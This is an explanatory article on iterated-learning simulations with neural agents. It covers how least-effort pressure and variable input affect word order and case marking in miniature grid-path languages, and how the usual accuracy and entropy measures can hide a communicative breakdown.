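# Iterated learning between neural agents: why least-effort pressure and unpredictable input can break communication

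## What chains of neural agents are meant to show

Iterated learning is a method for studying how a language changes as one learner after another picks it up. The first learner studies a set of examples and then produces examples of its own. The second learns only from those, the third only from the second's, and so on down the chain. Mistakes and preferences pass from each learner to the next, so a tendency too slight to notice in any one learner can become obvious in the language after ten or twenty rounds. Linguists have run such chains with simple computer programs and with people. More recently, researchers have used neural networks as the learners, partly to see how human-like the networks are and partly to test theories about why human languages look the way they do.

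Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Word-order biases in deep-agent emergent communication*, built a chain of agents that later experiments reused. The agents exchange directions on a grid. A meaning is a path, such as two steps left, one step right and three steps up, and the simplest language expresses this path as "left 2 right 1 up 3". This is a miniature language, a small artificial language whose rules the researchers design, so they can spot any departure from them. Each agent is a single neural network that can act as a speaker, producing an utterance for a given meaning, or as a listener, trying to recover the meaning from an utterance.

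The first agent learns from a corpus that a hand-written grammar generates. The researchers then freeze it, feed it paths and collect its utterances. A new network with random initial weights trains on these pairs of paths and utterances in both modes, then becomes the parent of the next. Each learner is one generation, and only the first sees the output of the original grammar. Where a parent has several ways of expressing the same path, the child's training counts any one of them as fully correct, so the language can drift towards the networks' own biases.

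### Where the method comes from

The linguist Simon Kirby introduced iterated learning in computer simulations that he published in 2001. Lian (2025), in *Emergence of linguistic universals in neural agents*, a doctoral thesis, describes the design: a child agent learns from its parent in the same way that the parent learned from its own predecessor. Kirby's populations began with unstructured languages and ended with compositional ones, in which the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts. (The English phrase "two dogs" is compositional. The word "dog" is not, since no part of it stands for fur or barking.)

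In 2008, Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith ran the chain in the laboratory with human participants. The first participant learned an artificial language with no structure, and each later one learned from what the previous participant had reproduced. People tended to garble the words they found hard to remember, so those words changed. Although no participant was trying to improve the language, the words that survived many rounds of learning were mostly those that fitted a pattern, because a pattern is easier to learn than a list.

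Typologists, who compare the world's languages, can show that a pattern is common, but a survey of existing languages does not reveal what produced it. Chains appeal to linguists because the researcher can pick the starting language, change one condition at a time and watch what follows. Running chains with people is expensive, and Lian notes that the languages therefore have to be tiny, the training short and the groups small. Most participants are also native English speakers, which may affect the results. Neural networks avoid these limits. Several groups have also reproduced Kirby's compositionality result with networks that invent a code from scratch, so when a neural chain fails to reproduce some other human pattern, we can't dismiss the failure by saying that networks are the wrong sort of learner for the method.

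### Word order and case marking

The pattern that matters most for the neural chains is how a sentence shows who does what to whom. English uses word order, so swapping the nouns in "The boy sees the girl" makes the girl the one who sees. In the Russian version, *Mal'čik vidit devočku*, the ending *-u* on the word for "girl" marks her as the one the boy sees. A Russian speaker can reverse the sentence to *Devočku vidit mal'čik*, and the boy still sees the girl, though the emphasis shifts. For the girl to do the seeing, her word has to end in *-a*. Czech works in much the same way. *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) gives a Czech sentence about a robot painting a cat in which all six orders of subject, verb and object are grammatical and have the same core meaning.

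Word order is the sequence of the parts of a sentence. In a fixed-order language, a phrase's position alone can show its role, while in a free-order language phrases can come in any order. Russian uses case marking, which shows the role on the word itself, but not for every noun. The word for "table", *stol*, has the same form as subject and as object.

The grid languages imitate both devices. A phrase's role is its place in the journey, and a marker is a word that states that role. With markers, the path from earlier becomes "first left 2 second right 1 third up 3". A free-order language can rearrange this as "third up 3 second right 1 first left 2" without losing information. Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021) point out in *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability* that if the order is free and there are no markers, a listener can't tell which leg comes first. A language may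 also have both fixed order and markers, which is called redundant coding because it shows every role twice. This path then takes nine words instead of six.

### How well the trade-off holds up

Since the two devices do the same job, one might expect a language that has either device to manage without the other. Half of this idea is the claim that free word order implies declension (nouns that change form for case, number or gender). *Universal 239*, an entry in the Universals Archive at the University of Konstanz, traces that claim to the grammarian Beauzée in 1767. The claim is based on eighteen languages, twelve of them Indo-European.

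Kaius Sinnemäki tested the pattern in 2008 on a sample of 50 languages. Case marking appeared in 18 of the 21 languages with free order but only 9 of the 29 with rigid order (tau-a = −0.54, p = 0.0002). The exceptions are nine languages that use both devices and three that use neither. The counts are from Sinnemäki's slides, *Language complexity*.

Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson (2015), in *Quantifying Word Order Freedom in Dependency Corpora*, replaced the labels "free" and "rigid" with a measurement on grammatically annotated text in 34 languages. They used conditional entropy, which is a measure of how unpredictable one thing remains once you know another:

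$$H(X \mid C) = -\sum_c p(c) \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,\log p(x \mid c)$$

Here $C$ describes a verb and the words that depend on it, but not their order, and $X$ is the order. $H$ is 0 if the description always determines the order, and rises as speakers vary the order more. For subjects and objects, Latin, Hungarian and Russian scored near the top and English, French and Irish near the bottom. Every language that scored above 0.625 had case marking, but Persian, Hindi and Turkish also mark case and yet keep subject and object in a fairly rigid order. The data therefore support something closer to a one-way implication (free order implies case marking) than a symmetrical trade-off. This matters for judging a simulation, because a chain that ends with both fixed order and markers resembles a fair number of real languages.

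In a much larger study, *The statistical trade-off between word order and word structure*, Koplenig, Meyer and colleagues (2016) used more than 1,500 translations of Bible books into almost 1,200 languages to estimate how much information each text carries in its word order and how much in the internal structure of its words. Languages that rely more on word order tend to rely less on word structure.

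Languages inherit features from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours, so twenty related languages are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) tested 191 proposed universals against Grambank, a database of grammatical features. Without any correction, 174 passed. After accounting for shared descent and geography, 89 passed, and 60 also passed a further test of whether the two features had evolved together. Universals that link word order to some other part of grammar did worst, with 8 of 72 surviving, but several of the survivors concern case marking, free word order and telling subjects from objects. This is probably the best evidence that the pattern is real, since most claims of its type fail the same test.

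Some results weaken the wider idea behind it, that a language that is complicated in one place will be simple in another. *The absence of a trade-off between morphological and syntactic complexity* (2024) reports a slightly positive relation between the complexity of word forms and that of sentence rules across 591 languages. With only features that clearly belong to word forms or to sentence rules, the correlation across 180 languages was about zero (−0.042). Bentz, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity trade-offs and equi-complexity in natural languages*, compared 28 complexity measures over 80 languages, and only about a third of the significant correlations were negative. Neither study contradicts Sinnemäki or Futrell, because an overall complexity score does not set order against case. But both suggest that order and case are a special pair, and that we should not expect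 every redundancy in a language to wear away.

Measurements of word-order flexibility are less reliable than the coefficients make them look. Levshina (2021), in *Cross-Linguistic Trade-Offs and Causal Relationships Between Cues to Grammatical Subject and Object*, found little variation in the order of subjects and objects in a million sentences of Japanese online news, although Japanese is a standard example of flexible order. Poelman, Tatariya and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Word-Order Flexibility Without Syntactic Annotations*, used a new measure to rank 20 languages by flexibility, once on Wikipedia and once on the Bible, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.27. They also concede that they cannot fully separate word order from word forms. A language with many endings has more distinct words, so each pair of words turns up less often, and these sparse counts can inflate its flexibility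 score. Some of the correlation between flexibility and case could therefore come from the way flexibility is measured, at least in studies that count individual words.

The direction of cause between rigid word order and case marking seems open. Levshina's sample of 30 languages gave a strong negative correlation between the two (ρ = −0.67), and an algorithm that infers causal structure from correlations linked them in 994 of 1,000 runs. In 344 of those runs it drew an arrowhead at case marking, and it never drew one at word order. Levshina suggests that a growing number of adults who learn a language late makes its order more rigid and wears down its endings, which leaves rather little for efficiency to explain. In *The evolutionary dynamics of how languages signal who does what to whom*, a different team analysed 1,705 languages along their family trees and found the opposite, that case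 marking tends to lead to flexible order. The second sample is far larger and the analysis takes descent into account, but its database records most features only as present or absent.

### Least effort and the need to be understood

The usual explanation for the pattern goes back to George Kingsley Zipf, who argued in 1949 that a principle of least effort shapes human behaviour, including language. His best-known evidence is that frequent words are short. English speakers use "the" and "of" constantly but rarely need a long word like "prestidigitation". On this view, a marker that repeats what word order already shows takes unnecessary effort, so speakers tend to drop it. If the markers are there anyway, fixed order is unnecessary, and speakers can use order for other purposes, such as mentioning familiar things first.

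The principle of least effort alone would predict silence, which takes the least effort of all. But the listener has to recover the meaning, so a speaker who wants to be understood must keep at least one cue to every role. A second cue can help when the listener mishears part of the sentence. Levshina gives an example that draws on earlier work by Gibson and colleagues. If noise drowns out the first two words of the English sentence "The mother hugs the boy", the listener can still tell that the boy is the object, because "the boy" comes after the verb. In a language that puts the verb last, both nouns come before it, so a listener who hears only one of them can't tell its role from its position. That may be why Persian, Hindi and Turkish, which all put the verb last, keep their case marking alongside a rigid word order.

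In principle, a chain can separate this account from Levshina's explanation based on adult learners, which a survey of existing languages cannot easily do. Researchers start the chain with a redundant language, leave out migration, conquest and the other events that affect real speech communities, and see whether the learners drop one of the two cues. In the laboratory, people learning a miniature language with optional markers use the markers less if the word order is fixed, as expected, even within a few days.

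The neural chains behaved differently. The networks of Chaabouni and colleagues passed redundant coding down the generations more or less intact. Lian and colleagues then tried two changes suggested by the human work, a built-in preference for short utterances and an initial language whose markers appeared unpredictably. Both led to breakdown, where listeners can no longer recover meanings from the language. The preference for brevity should have removed the surplus markers and kept the message, but whole phrases of the directions disappeared instead. Speakers still matched their parents' utterances almost as well as before.

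## Building the chain: the language, the agents and the hand-over

In these simulations, a child can match its parent almost perfectly while whole phrases disappear from the language. How this happens depends on what the agents talk about, how each one learns, and what passes from one generation to the next. In 2021 Lian and colleagues reused the 2019 code of Chaabouni and colleagues with a few settings changed, so one description covers both studies.

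### The paths and the three languages

A meaning is a path of one to five segments. Each segment goes left, right, up or down for one, two or three steps. Two neighbouring segments never go in the same direction, because two steps left followed by one step left would just be a single segment of three. The first segment can therefore take 4 × 3 = 12 forms. Each later one has only three directions open to it, so it can take 3 × 3 = 9. That gives 12 × 9ⁿ⁻¹ paths of *n* segments, and the total is

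$$\sum_{n=1}^{5} 12 \times 9^{\,n-1} = 12 + 108 + 972 + 8{,}748 + 78{,}732 = 88{,}572$$

Nearly nine in ten paths have the full five segments, so any average over all paths mostly reflects the longest ones. The researchers randomly split the pairs of paths and utterances into 80% for training, 10% for validation (checking progress during training and deciding when to stop) and 10% for the final test.

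The grammar has very few rules. An utterance is a string of phrases, one per segment, and each phrase is a command followed by a quantity:

```
Utterance → Phrase1 Phrase2 ... PhraseN
Phrase    → Command Quantity
Command   → left | right | up | down
Quantity  → 1 | 2 | 3
```

A language with markers changes only the second rule, which then puts a marker in front of each command. Lian gives this example, a path that goes up two steps, left three and down one:

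| Language | Utterance | Words for *n* segments | Words here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | up 2 left 3 down 1 | 2*n* | 6 |
| Fixed order with markers | first up 2 second left 3 third down 1 | 3*n* | 9 |
| Free order with markers | the line above, or any of the five other orders of its phrases, such as third down 1 first up 2 second left 3 | 3*n* | 9 |

Lian writes the markers as m1, m2 and m3. The figure in the 2021 paper omits one step left from this path, which can confuse anyone checking an implementation against it. Across all 88,572 paths, utterances average about 9.8 words without markers and 14.6 with them. A chain that loses only its markers should therefore settle near 9.8 words, and a lower average means that information has been lost.

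"Fixed order" here usually means that the phrases follow the path from start to finish. Chaabouni and colleagues also tried the reverse order and three arbitrary but consistent orders. Lian and colleagues kept only the forward order because they wanted to compare redundant with non-redundant languages. Neither study ran chains on languages with free order and no markers, in which most utterances fit several paths.

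Researchers who simulate language with neural networks more often let the agents invent a code from scratch. Lian gives two reasons for starting from a designed language instead. Only the agents that invented a code can understand it, so researchers have to decipher it before they can say anything specific about its grammar. Such agents also mostly end up with something like a vocabulary, which is of little use for studying word order.

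The path language has its own weakness, which is that a path is already a sequence. A speaker of the forward language can go through its input from left to right and write a phrase for each segment. Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, point out that such agents may prefer languages that rearrange the input as little as possible. They were discussing another result of the 2019 study, that the agents came to avoid splitting a phrase around other words, but the point also applies to phrase order. Later experiments avoid the problem by using meanings with no built-in order, such as an action with its agent and patient.

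### Inside an agent

Each agent is an encoder-decoder network. The encoder reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and the decoder then writes another sequence the same way. When the agent speaks, it turns path symbols into words, and when it listens, it does the reverse.

Both halves are a single layer of LSTM (long short-term memory) units. An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network, which means that it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it after every symbol. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain why a plain recurrent network struggles with long sequences: the same few numbers have to serve the current decision and also carry information forward for later ones. An LSTM keeps a second list for the carrying, and uses "gates" to control what enters and leaves it:

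$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the carried list after symbol $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $g_t$ is the new information that the symbol brings, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current symbol and the previous hidden state. The network erases old entries where $f_t$ is near 0 and adds new information where $i_t$ is near 1, while $o_t$ determines how much of the result the rest of the network can use at step $t$. This design suits paths because the encoder has to count the steps in a segment and restart the count when the direction changes.

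In the basic design, the decoder sees only the encoder's final hidden state, so twenty or so numbers have to hold the entire path. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck in machine translation and let the decoder look back at every state of the encoder. This is attention. In the simplest version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the decoder scores each encoder state by its similarity to the decoder's own current state, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

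$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(h^{d}_{i-1} \cdot h^{e}_{j})}{\sum_k \exp(h^{d}_{i-1} \cdot h^{e}_{k})}, \qquad a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h^{e}_{j}$$

In these formulas, $h^{e}_{j}$ is the encoder's state after input symbol $j$, $h^{d}_{i-1}$ is the decoder's state just before it writes word $i$, and $a_i$ is the summary that helps it choose that word. When a trained speaker is about to write "down" in the example, it can put most of the weight on the last step of the path. Chaabouni and colleagues also tried agents without attention, but these learned too slowly for experiments over many generations, so all the chains use attention.

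Speaking and listening also share their embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each symbol. The encoder looks up a symbol's list when it reads the symbol, and the decoder compares its state with the same list when it decides whether to write it. Practice in either speaking or listening therefore changes the numbers used for both. The shared table holds both path symbols and words, with separate entries for the move LEFT and the word "left". Chaabouni and colleagues found similar results without sharing, but the agents learned more slowly.

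These networks are tiny. The 2019 study tried 16 and 20 hidden units and kept whichever did better on the validation set, and the 2021 study used 20 throughout. By a rough count, that makes ten thousand weights for a training set of some 70,000 paths. The agents can hardly be memorising the paths one by one, so an agent that reaches near-perfect test accuracy has presumably learned something close to the grammar.

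### Training a speaker when many answers are right

During training, the decoder predicts each word from the *correct* previous word, even if its own guess was different. This method is called teacher forcing. If the target is "up 2 left 3" and the network guesses "1" after "up", the guess counts as an error, but the network predicts the next word from the correct "2". Learning is faster because an early mistake does not spoil the rest of the example. When an agent speaks on its own, nothing corrects a wrong word, and the agent predicts the next word from it.

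Listening needs nothing more, since every utterance in the three languages has exactly one path. Speaking a free-order language is harder to train, because a three-segment path has six correct utterances and a five-segment path has 120. If the corpus gave only one of them for each path, the network would pay a penalty for opening with "second" where the listed utterance happened to open with "third", although both are correct. The only way to avoid the penalty would be to memorise an arbitrary order for every path. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore train the speaker on several target utterances per path:

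$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{u \in U_j} \sum_{k=1}^{|u|} \log p_\theta(u_k \mid u_{k-1}, h_{j,k})$$

The set $U_j$ holds the $n_j$ target utterances for path $j$, $u_k$ is the $k$-th word of utterance $u$, $h_{j,k}$ is the decoder's state at that point, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to a word. The innermost sum is the usual penalty for one utterance, which grows as the network assigns lower probability to the correct words. The middle sum averages this penalty over the targets for one path, and the outer sum adds these averages over all paths.

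The formula follows from a stated aim, that the speaker should give every correct utterance the same probability. Call that ideal distribution $P$. The standard measure of how far the network's distribution is from it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_u P(u \mid t)\,\log\frac{P(u \mid t)}{p_\theta(u \mid t)} = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}\,\log p_\theta(u \mid t)$$

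for a path $t$. Training cannot change the constant, so making $D$ as small as possible is the same as making the last term as small as possible, and for one path that term is the loss above. An average over all 120 orders would be slow to compute. The 2019 study estimates it from six utterances drawn at random. One consequence is easy to overlook when comparing languages: a perfect speaker of a free-order language still has a loss of log 120 ≈ 4.8 on a five-segment path, because it has to spread its probability over 120 utterances, while a perfect speaker of a fixed-order language has a loss of zero. The raw loss therefore does not show which language an agent has learned better.

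Lian and colleagues replaced the special loss with the ordinary one, putting several utterances for the same path into the training corpus as separate examples. The results were very similar, as the algebra suggests, since the two sums differ only by a constant factor when every path has the same number of targets. The simpler version also let them use more complicated languages without rewriting the training procedure.

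### The hand-over

One generation replaces another in five steps:

1. The first agent, generation 0, trains on the grammar's corpus, and the researchers then freeze its weights.
2. The frozen agent receives paths and produces utterances for each one (six in the 2019 study) by sampling from its own word probabilities. Some of the six may be identical.
3. A child with the same architecture and new random weights trains on these pairs, both as speaker and as listener.
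4. The child's training stops when its accuracy on the validation set no longer improves. For speaking, the check compares the child's utterance with utterances sampled from the parent, and any match counts as correct.
5. The researchers discard the parent, freeze the child and return to step 2 with the child as the new parent.

In step 2, the parent samples each word at random according to its probabilities. When testing an agent, both studies instead use greedy choice, which always takes the most probable word. If parents also taught greedily, one that had learned all six orders of a three-segment path would pass on only one, and free order would disappear after one generation. Sampling preserves the other orders, but it sometimes picks words to which the parent gives low probability, including wrong ones, and nothing in the child's input marks these as mistakes.

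The stopping rule in step 4 allows another kind of drift, because a child can stop with a perfect score while using a quite different mixture of orders from its parent's.

The hand-over does not use the parent's ability to listen. The child trains on each utterance without any test of whether the parent, or anyone else, could recover the path from it. The child also never uses the language with another agent. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) classes the design as vertical transmission between successive generations of one agent each, and objects that cultural evolution takes place in populations whose members try out, observe and copy each other's behaviour.

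The two studies differ mainly in how long they ran the chains and how often they repeated them:

| Setting | 2019 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 16 or 20, whichever did better | 20 |
| Batch size (examples per weight update) | 16 or 32, whichever did better | 16 |
| Generations | 10 | 20, or 10 where the trend was already clear |
| Runs with different random seeds | 5, but 25 for free order with markers | 3 |
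| Stopping rule | no gain in validation accuracy for 5 epochs | no gain in speaking or listening for 5 epochs |
| Maximum training per generation | 500 epochs | 100 epochs |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The seed sets the random numbers, such as the initial weights, that make one run differ from another. Chaabouni and colleagues raised the number of runs for free order to 25, with five chains from each of five first agents, because the final language depended heavily on the seed and results varied too much across five runs. Three runs per condition is few by that standard. It is probably enough to detect a language that breaks down, but rather few for judging a slight shift between one kind of utterance and another.

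### What ten generations did to order and markers

Before running any chains, Chaabouni and colleagues measured how quickly single agents learned each language, assuming that languages learned faster suit the learner better. Speakers with attention learned the forward order fastest, and did so faster without markers than with them. They learned free order faster with markers. Human languages show the same trade-off between fixed order and markers, although these networks have no built-in pressure to save effort. The trade-off did not extend to listening, where the same agents also learned the reverse and arbitrary orders faster with markers.

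A chain might have amplified the speakers' preference. The researchers expected redundant languages to lose their markers or loosen their order. They thought the free-order language might stay the same or change as English did, from flexible order and rich case marking a thousand years ago to fixed order and very little case today.

Across all test paths and all the redundant languages, children produced the same number of markers in every generation. They also did not begin to vary the order of phrases. The last listener in the chain could still interpret the original fixed-order languages perfectly. Speaking accuracy fell slightly, though the decline Chaabouni and colleagues plot stays between 95% and 100%. The decline was smallest for the forward language without markers and largest for the arbitrary orders without markers, which is at least weak evidence that the more natural language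 was the easiest to preserve.

The free-order language with markers did change. After ten generations, speakers still matched their parents on 99.82% of test paths and listeners recovered 100%, averaged over the 25 runs. But the variety of orders shrank over the generations, and the drop was already clear in the first agent. On the longest paths, which allow 120 orders, no agent in the last generation used more than 10. Entropy, the measure of unpredictability used earlier for real languages, therefore fell from 6.9 bits to at most 3.3 on these paths.

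The orders that survived differed from run to run and did not necessarily follow the path. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that agents with attention learn any fixed order so easily that none has an advantage. If chance makes one order slightly more common in one generation, the next generation learns from that skewed sample, and the order spreads. This also counts against the worry about meanings that are already sequences, at least for this language, because a strong preference for copying the input should have made the forward order win more consistently.

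Real free-order languages also favour some orders, so the narrowing is realistic in that respect. But it runs against the trade-off, because the language kept every marker while its order became more predictable. If anything, the roles of phrases were marked more redundantly at the end than at the beginning. Nothing in the training penalised the use of markers, and no child heard a parent leave one out on purpose.

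### How small copying errors add up

The chain could still decay despite ten generations of near-perfect copying, because small losses add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation loses 1% of the mappings between paths and utterances, that the losses fall at random, and that later generations never repair them. After $g$ generations the share still intact is $0.99^g$, which is about 90% after 10 generations and 82% after 20.

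This gets worse as utterances get longer. Suppose a parent picks a wrong word once in a thousand times. A five-segment path with markers takes 15 words, so the parent would get the whole utterance right 98.5% of the time, and only about 74% of the mappings would be intact after 20 generations. Without markers, the utterance has ten words and 82% of the mappings would be intact. Both figures again assume that nobody repairs any errors.

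If speakers had lost 0.18% in each generation, which was the gap to perfect accuracy in the 2019 result, 96% would remain after 20 generations. The real chain did better than that. Children probably also help by repairing some of their parents' errors. A child trains on tens of thousands of paths, so an isolated slip contradicts a pattern that almost all the other examples support. A small network has little capacity for exceptions, so it tends to learn the pattern and drop the slip. This protection is weaker when the language is less regular. When Lian and colleagues started a chain from a mixture of three kinds of utterance, listening accuracy fell slowly but steadily over 20 generations, which they attribute to sampling errors by the parents and ordinary learning errors by the children.

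Errors that lean in one direction add up, because each generation pushes the language the same way. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a chain by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which 300 generations of ten simple networks each learned the meanings of words like "all" and "most". The children saw only part of their parents' language and copied it imperfectly. Under some settings, the accumulated changes consistently turned random meanings into monotone ones. "Most" is monotone because if most students read the book aloud, then most students read the book. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) credits Griffiths and Kalish with a proof that, for one idealised kind of learner, the chain ends up reflecting what the learners expected before they heard any language.

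Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, modelled a chain in which they varied how much information one learner could send to the next. Small increases sometimes led to large jumps in what the population eventually achieved. Their model deals with accumulating knowledge and doesn't include grammar, but it is a reason not to extrapolate linearly from the first few generations of a language chain to the twentieth.

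## Measuring whether the language still works

In the chains that Lian and colleagues ran, a preference for short utterances broke the language, but speaking accuracy hardly changed, mostly because of how they calculated it.

At generation 0, a speaker's utterance for a test path is correct if the grammar allows it. From generation 1 on, the researchers sample 120 utterances for the same path from the child's parent, and the child's utterance is correct if it matches any of them. A five-segment path has 120 possible orders, but the researchers draw 120 samples for every path, even in a fixed-order language where only one utterance is right.

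This leniency suits free-order languages, where a child may prefer a different order from its parent's without making a mistake. But the original grammar is not used after generation 0, so if the parent sometimes omits a phrase, omitting it counts as correct for the child.

Suppose a parent produces one particular faulty utterance for a path 1% of the time. The probability that it turns up at least once among 120 samples is

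$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 0.70$$

A child that used this faulty variant for every path would have a speaking accuracy of about 70%, although 99% of its parent's utterances were correct. If the parent made the error 5% of the time, the child's accuracy would be 99.8%. Real children mostly learn what their parents produce most often, so they are unlikely to adopt a variant everywhere if the parent uses it only 1% of the time. But the score is almost useless as a warning while a faulty variant spreads, because a child gets a hit whether it still speaks correctly or has adopted the faulty variant.

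*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* measures agreement more strictly, as the probability that two agents produce the same symbol for the same scene. In the 1% example, parent and child would agree 1% of the time.

The 120 samples can also make a language look worse than it is. If a parent uses all 120 orders of a five-segment path equally often, any one order is missing from the samples with probability (119/120)¹²⁰, or about 37%. A child that learned the language perfectly would then have a speaking accuracy of only about 63% on these paths, whereas generation 0, which the researchers score against the whole grammar, would have 100%. A drop between generations 0 and 1 may therefore come from the scoring method rather than from a change in the language.

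For the language that drops markers at random, Lian uses 24 samples and paths of at most four segments, which lowers the 70% in the example to 21%. The published account of that experiment also contradicts itself. According to the text, speaking and listening accuracy both fell, but according to a note on the plot, the speaking curve can't be seen because it nearly overlaps the curve for another language, whose speaking accuracy stayed high.

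Chaabouni and colleagues introduced this way of scoring and considered it a reasonable measure of communicative success, reasoning that the utterance belongs to the path in the ground truth. That is right for generation 0, but for later generations the ground truth is whatever the parent produces.

### One path, five measures

Lian and colleagues publish six sampled utterances per generation, with duplicates removed, for a single path: one step right, two up, one down and three right. In the chain that began with fixed order and markers and then had a medium preference for short utterances (ℓ = 3), the first two generations describe the path perfectly in twelve words. Generation 5 has three variants, one of which adds a fifth phrase for a segment that isn't in the path. By generation 10 none of the samples is complete, and the shortest, "M1 right 1" ("first right 1" in the notation used earlier),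 leaves out three of the four segments.

| Measure | Result for "first right 1" |
|---|---|
| Speaking accuracy | Correct, if the parent produced it even once in 120 samples |
| Listening accuracy | Almost certainly wrong |
| Average utterance length | 3 words instead of 12, apparently a large saving |
| Utterance type | "Other" |
| Entropy of phrase orders | 0 bits, because one phrase has only one order |

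Three of the five results look fine or even good. If a speaker used this utterance for every path that begins with one step right, a listener would have to guess among 7,381 paths.

### Which utterances the listener hears

Each utterance in the designed languages has one correct path, but listening accuracy also depends on whose utterances the listener hears, which neither study states outright. The test utterances almost certainly came from the parent, judging by the results for the mixed language with a preference for short utterances. Two thirds of the utterances in its starting corpus had markers. The marked forms disappeared within a few generations, yet listening accuracy stayed stable. If the researchers had tested listeners on the starting corpus, the children would have met markers they had never heard in training, and accuracy would have collapsed at once. Anyone who reuses the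 code should confirm the source of the test utterances before comparing numbers.

The parent's utterances are also the better choice for a listening test, because a language can change and still work. Modern English speakers would fail a listening test in Old English, but they understand each other. The choice hardly matters for the fixed-order chains of Chaabouni and colleagues, because those languages barely changed.

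When the child listens to its parent's utterances, listening accuracy measures how well meaning gets from parent to child. If the parent says "up 3" for two steps up and the child takes it to mean three steps up, the child's answer is marked wrong even though it understood the words correctly. The measure also lags by a generation, since faults in what generation 6 produces show up in the listening accuracy of generation 7, and no listener tests the last speaker in the chain.

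Both accuracies count a path as correct only if every segment is correct. A listener that recovers each segment independently with probability 0.95 gets a whole five-segment path right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Accuracy per segment would show whether a language has become slightly less accurate on all paths or no longer conveys some paths at all.

### Length, types and order

Average utterance length is the total number of words divided by the number of utterances. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of work on languages that agents invent, describes it as a way to assess how far agents compress their messages. But it can't distinguish compression from lost information. It can also stay flat during a breakdown, as it did in the language with randomly missing markers, partly because an added phrase in one utterance offsets a lost phrase in another. Utterances can even fall below the floor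 of two words per segment without becoming ambiguous. For example, a language that left out the quantity whenever it was 1 would describe the path above as "right up 2 down right 3". Length is informative only alongside a measure of understanding, and later studies plot the two together.

To measure utterance types, Lian and colleagues count the utterances that fit each designed pattern: fixed or free order, with or without markers, or with some markers missing. They label everything else "other". Of the five measures, only this one still refers to the original grammars in later generations. That makes it valuable, but it has three weaknesses.

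The classifier has to check the utterance against the path. "First right 1" correctly describes a path of one step right, but a program that looked only at form would file it under fixed order with markers whatever the path was. The "other" category also combines very different errors. The published samples include missing phrases, surplus phrases, phrases without a quantity, and a well-formed utterance with "up 3" where the path goes up two. Splitting the category by type of error takes little work and would show what the language is losing. Some utterances in it may still be intelligible, since shorthand that omits the quantity 1 would also be classified as "other".

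Entropy, introduced earlier for real languages, takes a simpler form for phrase orders:

$$H = -\sum_{o} p(o)\,\log_2 p(o)$$

where $p(o)$ is the share of utterances with order $o$. For paths of two segments with markers:

```
first-second 50%, second-first 50%:  H = 1 bit
first-second 90%, second-first 10%:  H = 0.47 bits
```

Chaabouni and colleagues computed the entropy of phrase order over all test paths together, which can hide a rule. Suppose a language puts the second phrase first exactly when the path begins with a left turn, as a quarter of the paths do. The pooled entropy is 0.81 bits, although anyone who knows the path can predict the order exactly. Detecting such a rule requires sampling many utterances of the *same* path and averaging the entropies across paths. Six samples per path are too few, because their entropy cannot exceed log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, while free order on a five-segment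 path has 6.9 bits.

### Greedy tests, sampled lessons and single seeds

The greedy test uses only the most probable words, so it can miss errors in the sampled utterances that children learn from. If a parent gives the right utterance 60% of the time and various wrong ones otherwise, its greedy output may be perfect even though 40% of the child's training examples are wrong. Researchers can detect these errors by sampling utterances from each parent as it teaches and reporting how many identify the path.

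Lian and colleagues plot accuracy and length averaged over three seeds, but show the distribution of utterance types for only one. A rise in "other" utterances in that run therefore can't be matched to the generation at which average listening accuracy falls.

Averaging across chains can also make a sudden breakdown look gradual. If listening accuracy in three chains drops from 100% to 0 in a single step, at generations 5, 7 and 9 respectively, the average falls to 67%, then 33%, then 0. Plotting each chain separately avoids this, and is easy with only three.

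### Messages that nobody uses

Earlier research on agents that invent their own codes ran into similar problems. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent picks an action and the rewards come from a payoff table redrawn every round. The agents could send each other messages before acting. Each agent's messages predicted its next action, which looks like communication. But when the researchers trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, the link between an agent's messages and its actions was about as strong (0.198 against 0.202 in the smallest game, on a measure of shared information).

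The messages were a by-product of the architecture, because the same hidden layers fed both the action and the message, and what the network computed to choose an action also affected its message. With separate networks, the link between the two mostly disappeared (0.028).

Lowe and colleagues call it positive signalling when messages carry information about what the sender sees or does, and positive listening when they change what the receiver does. In their games, positive signalling occurred without positive listening. High speaking accuracy in a chain does not establish even positive signalling. If every agent described every path as "first right 1", each child would match its parent perfectly, but the utterances would carry no information. Low entropy does not establish it either, as Lowe and colleagues point out, because an agent that always sends the same message has low entropy.

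They recommend using several measures and intervening, which means changing a message and observing what the receiver does differently. They accept task success alone as adequate in games where the agents only communicate, and the equivalent for the path languages is listening accuracy.

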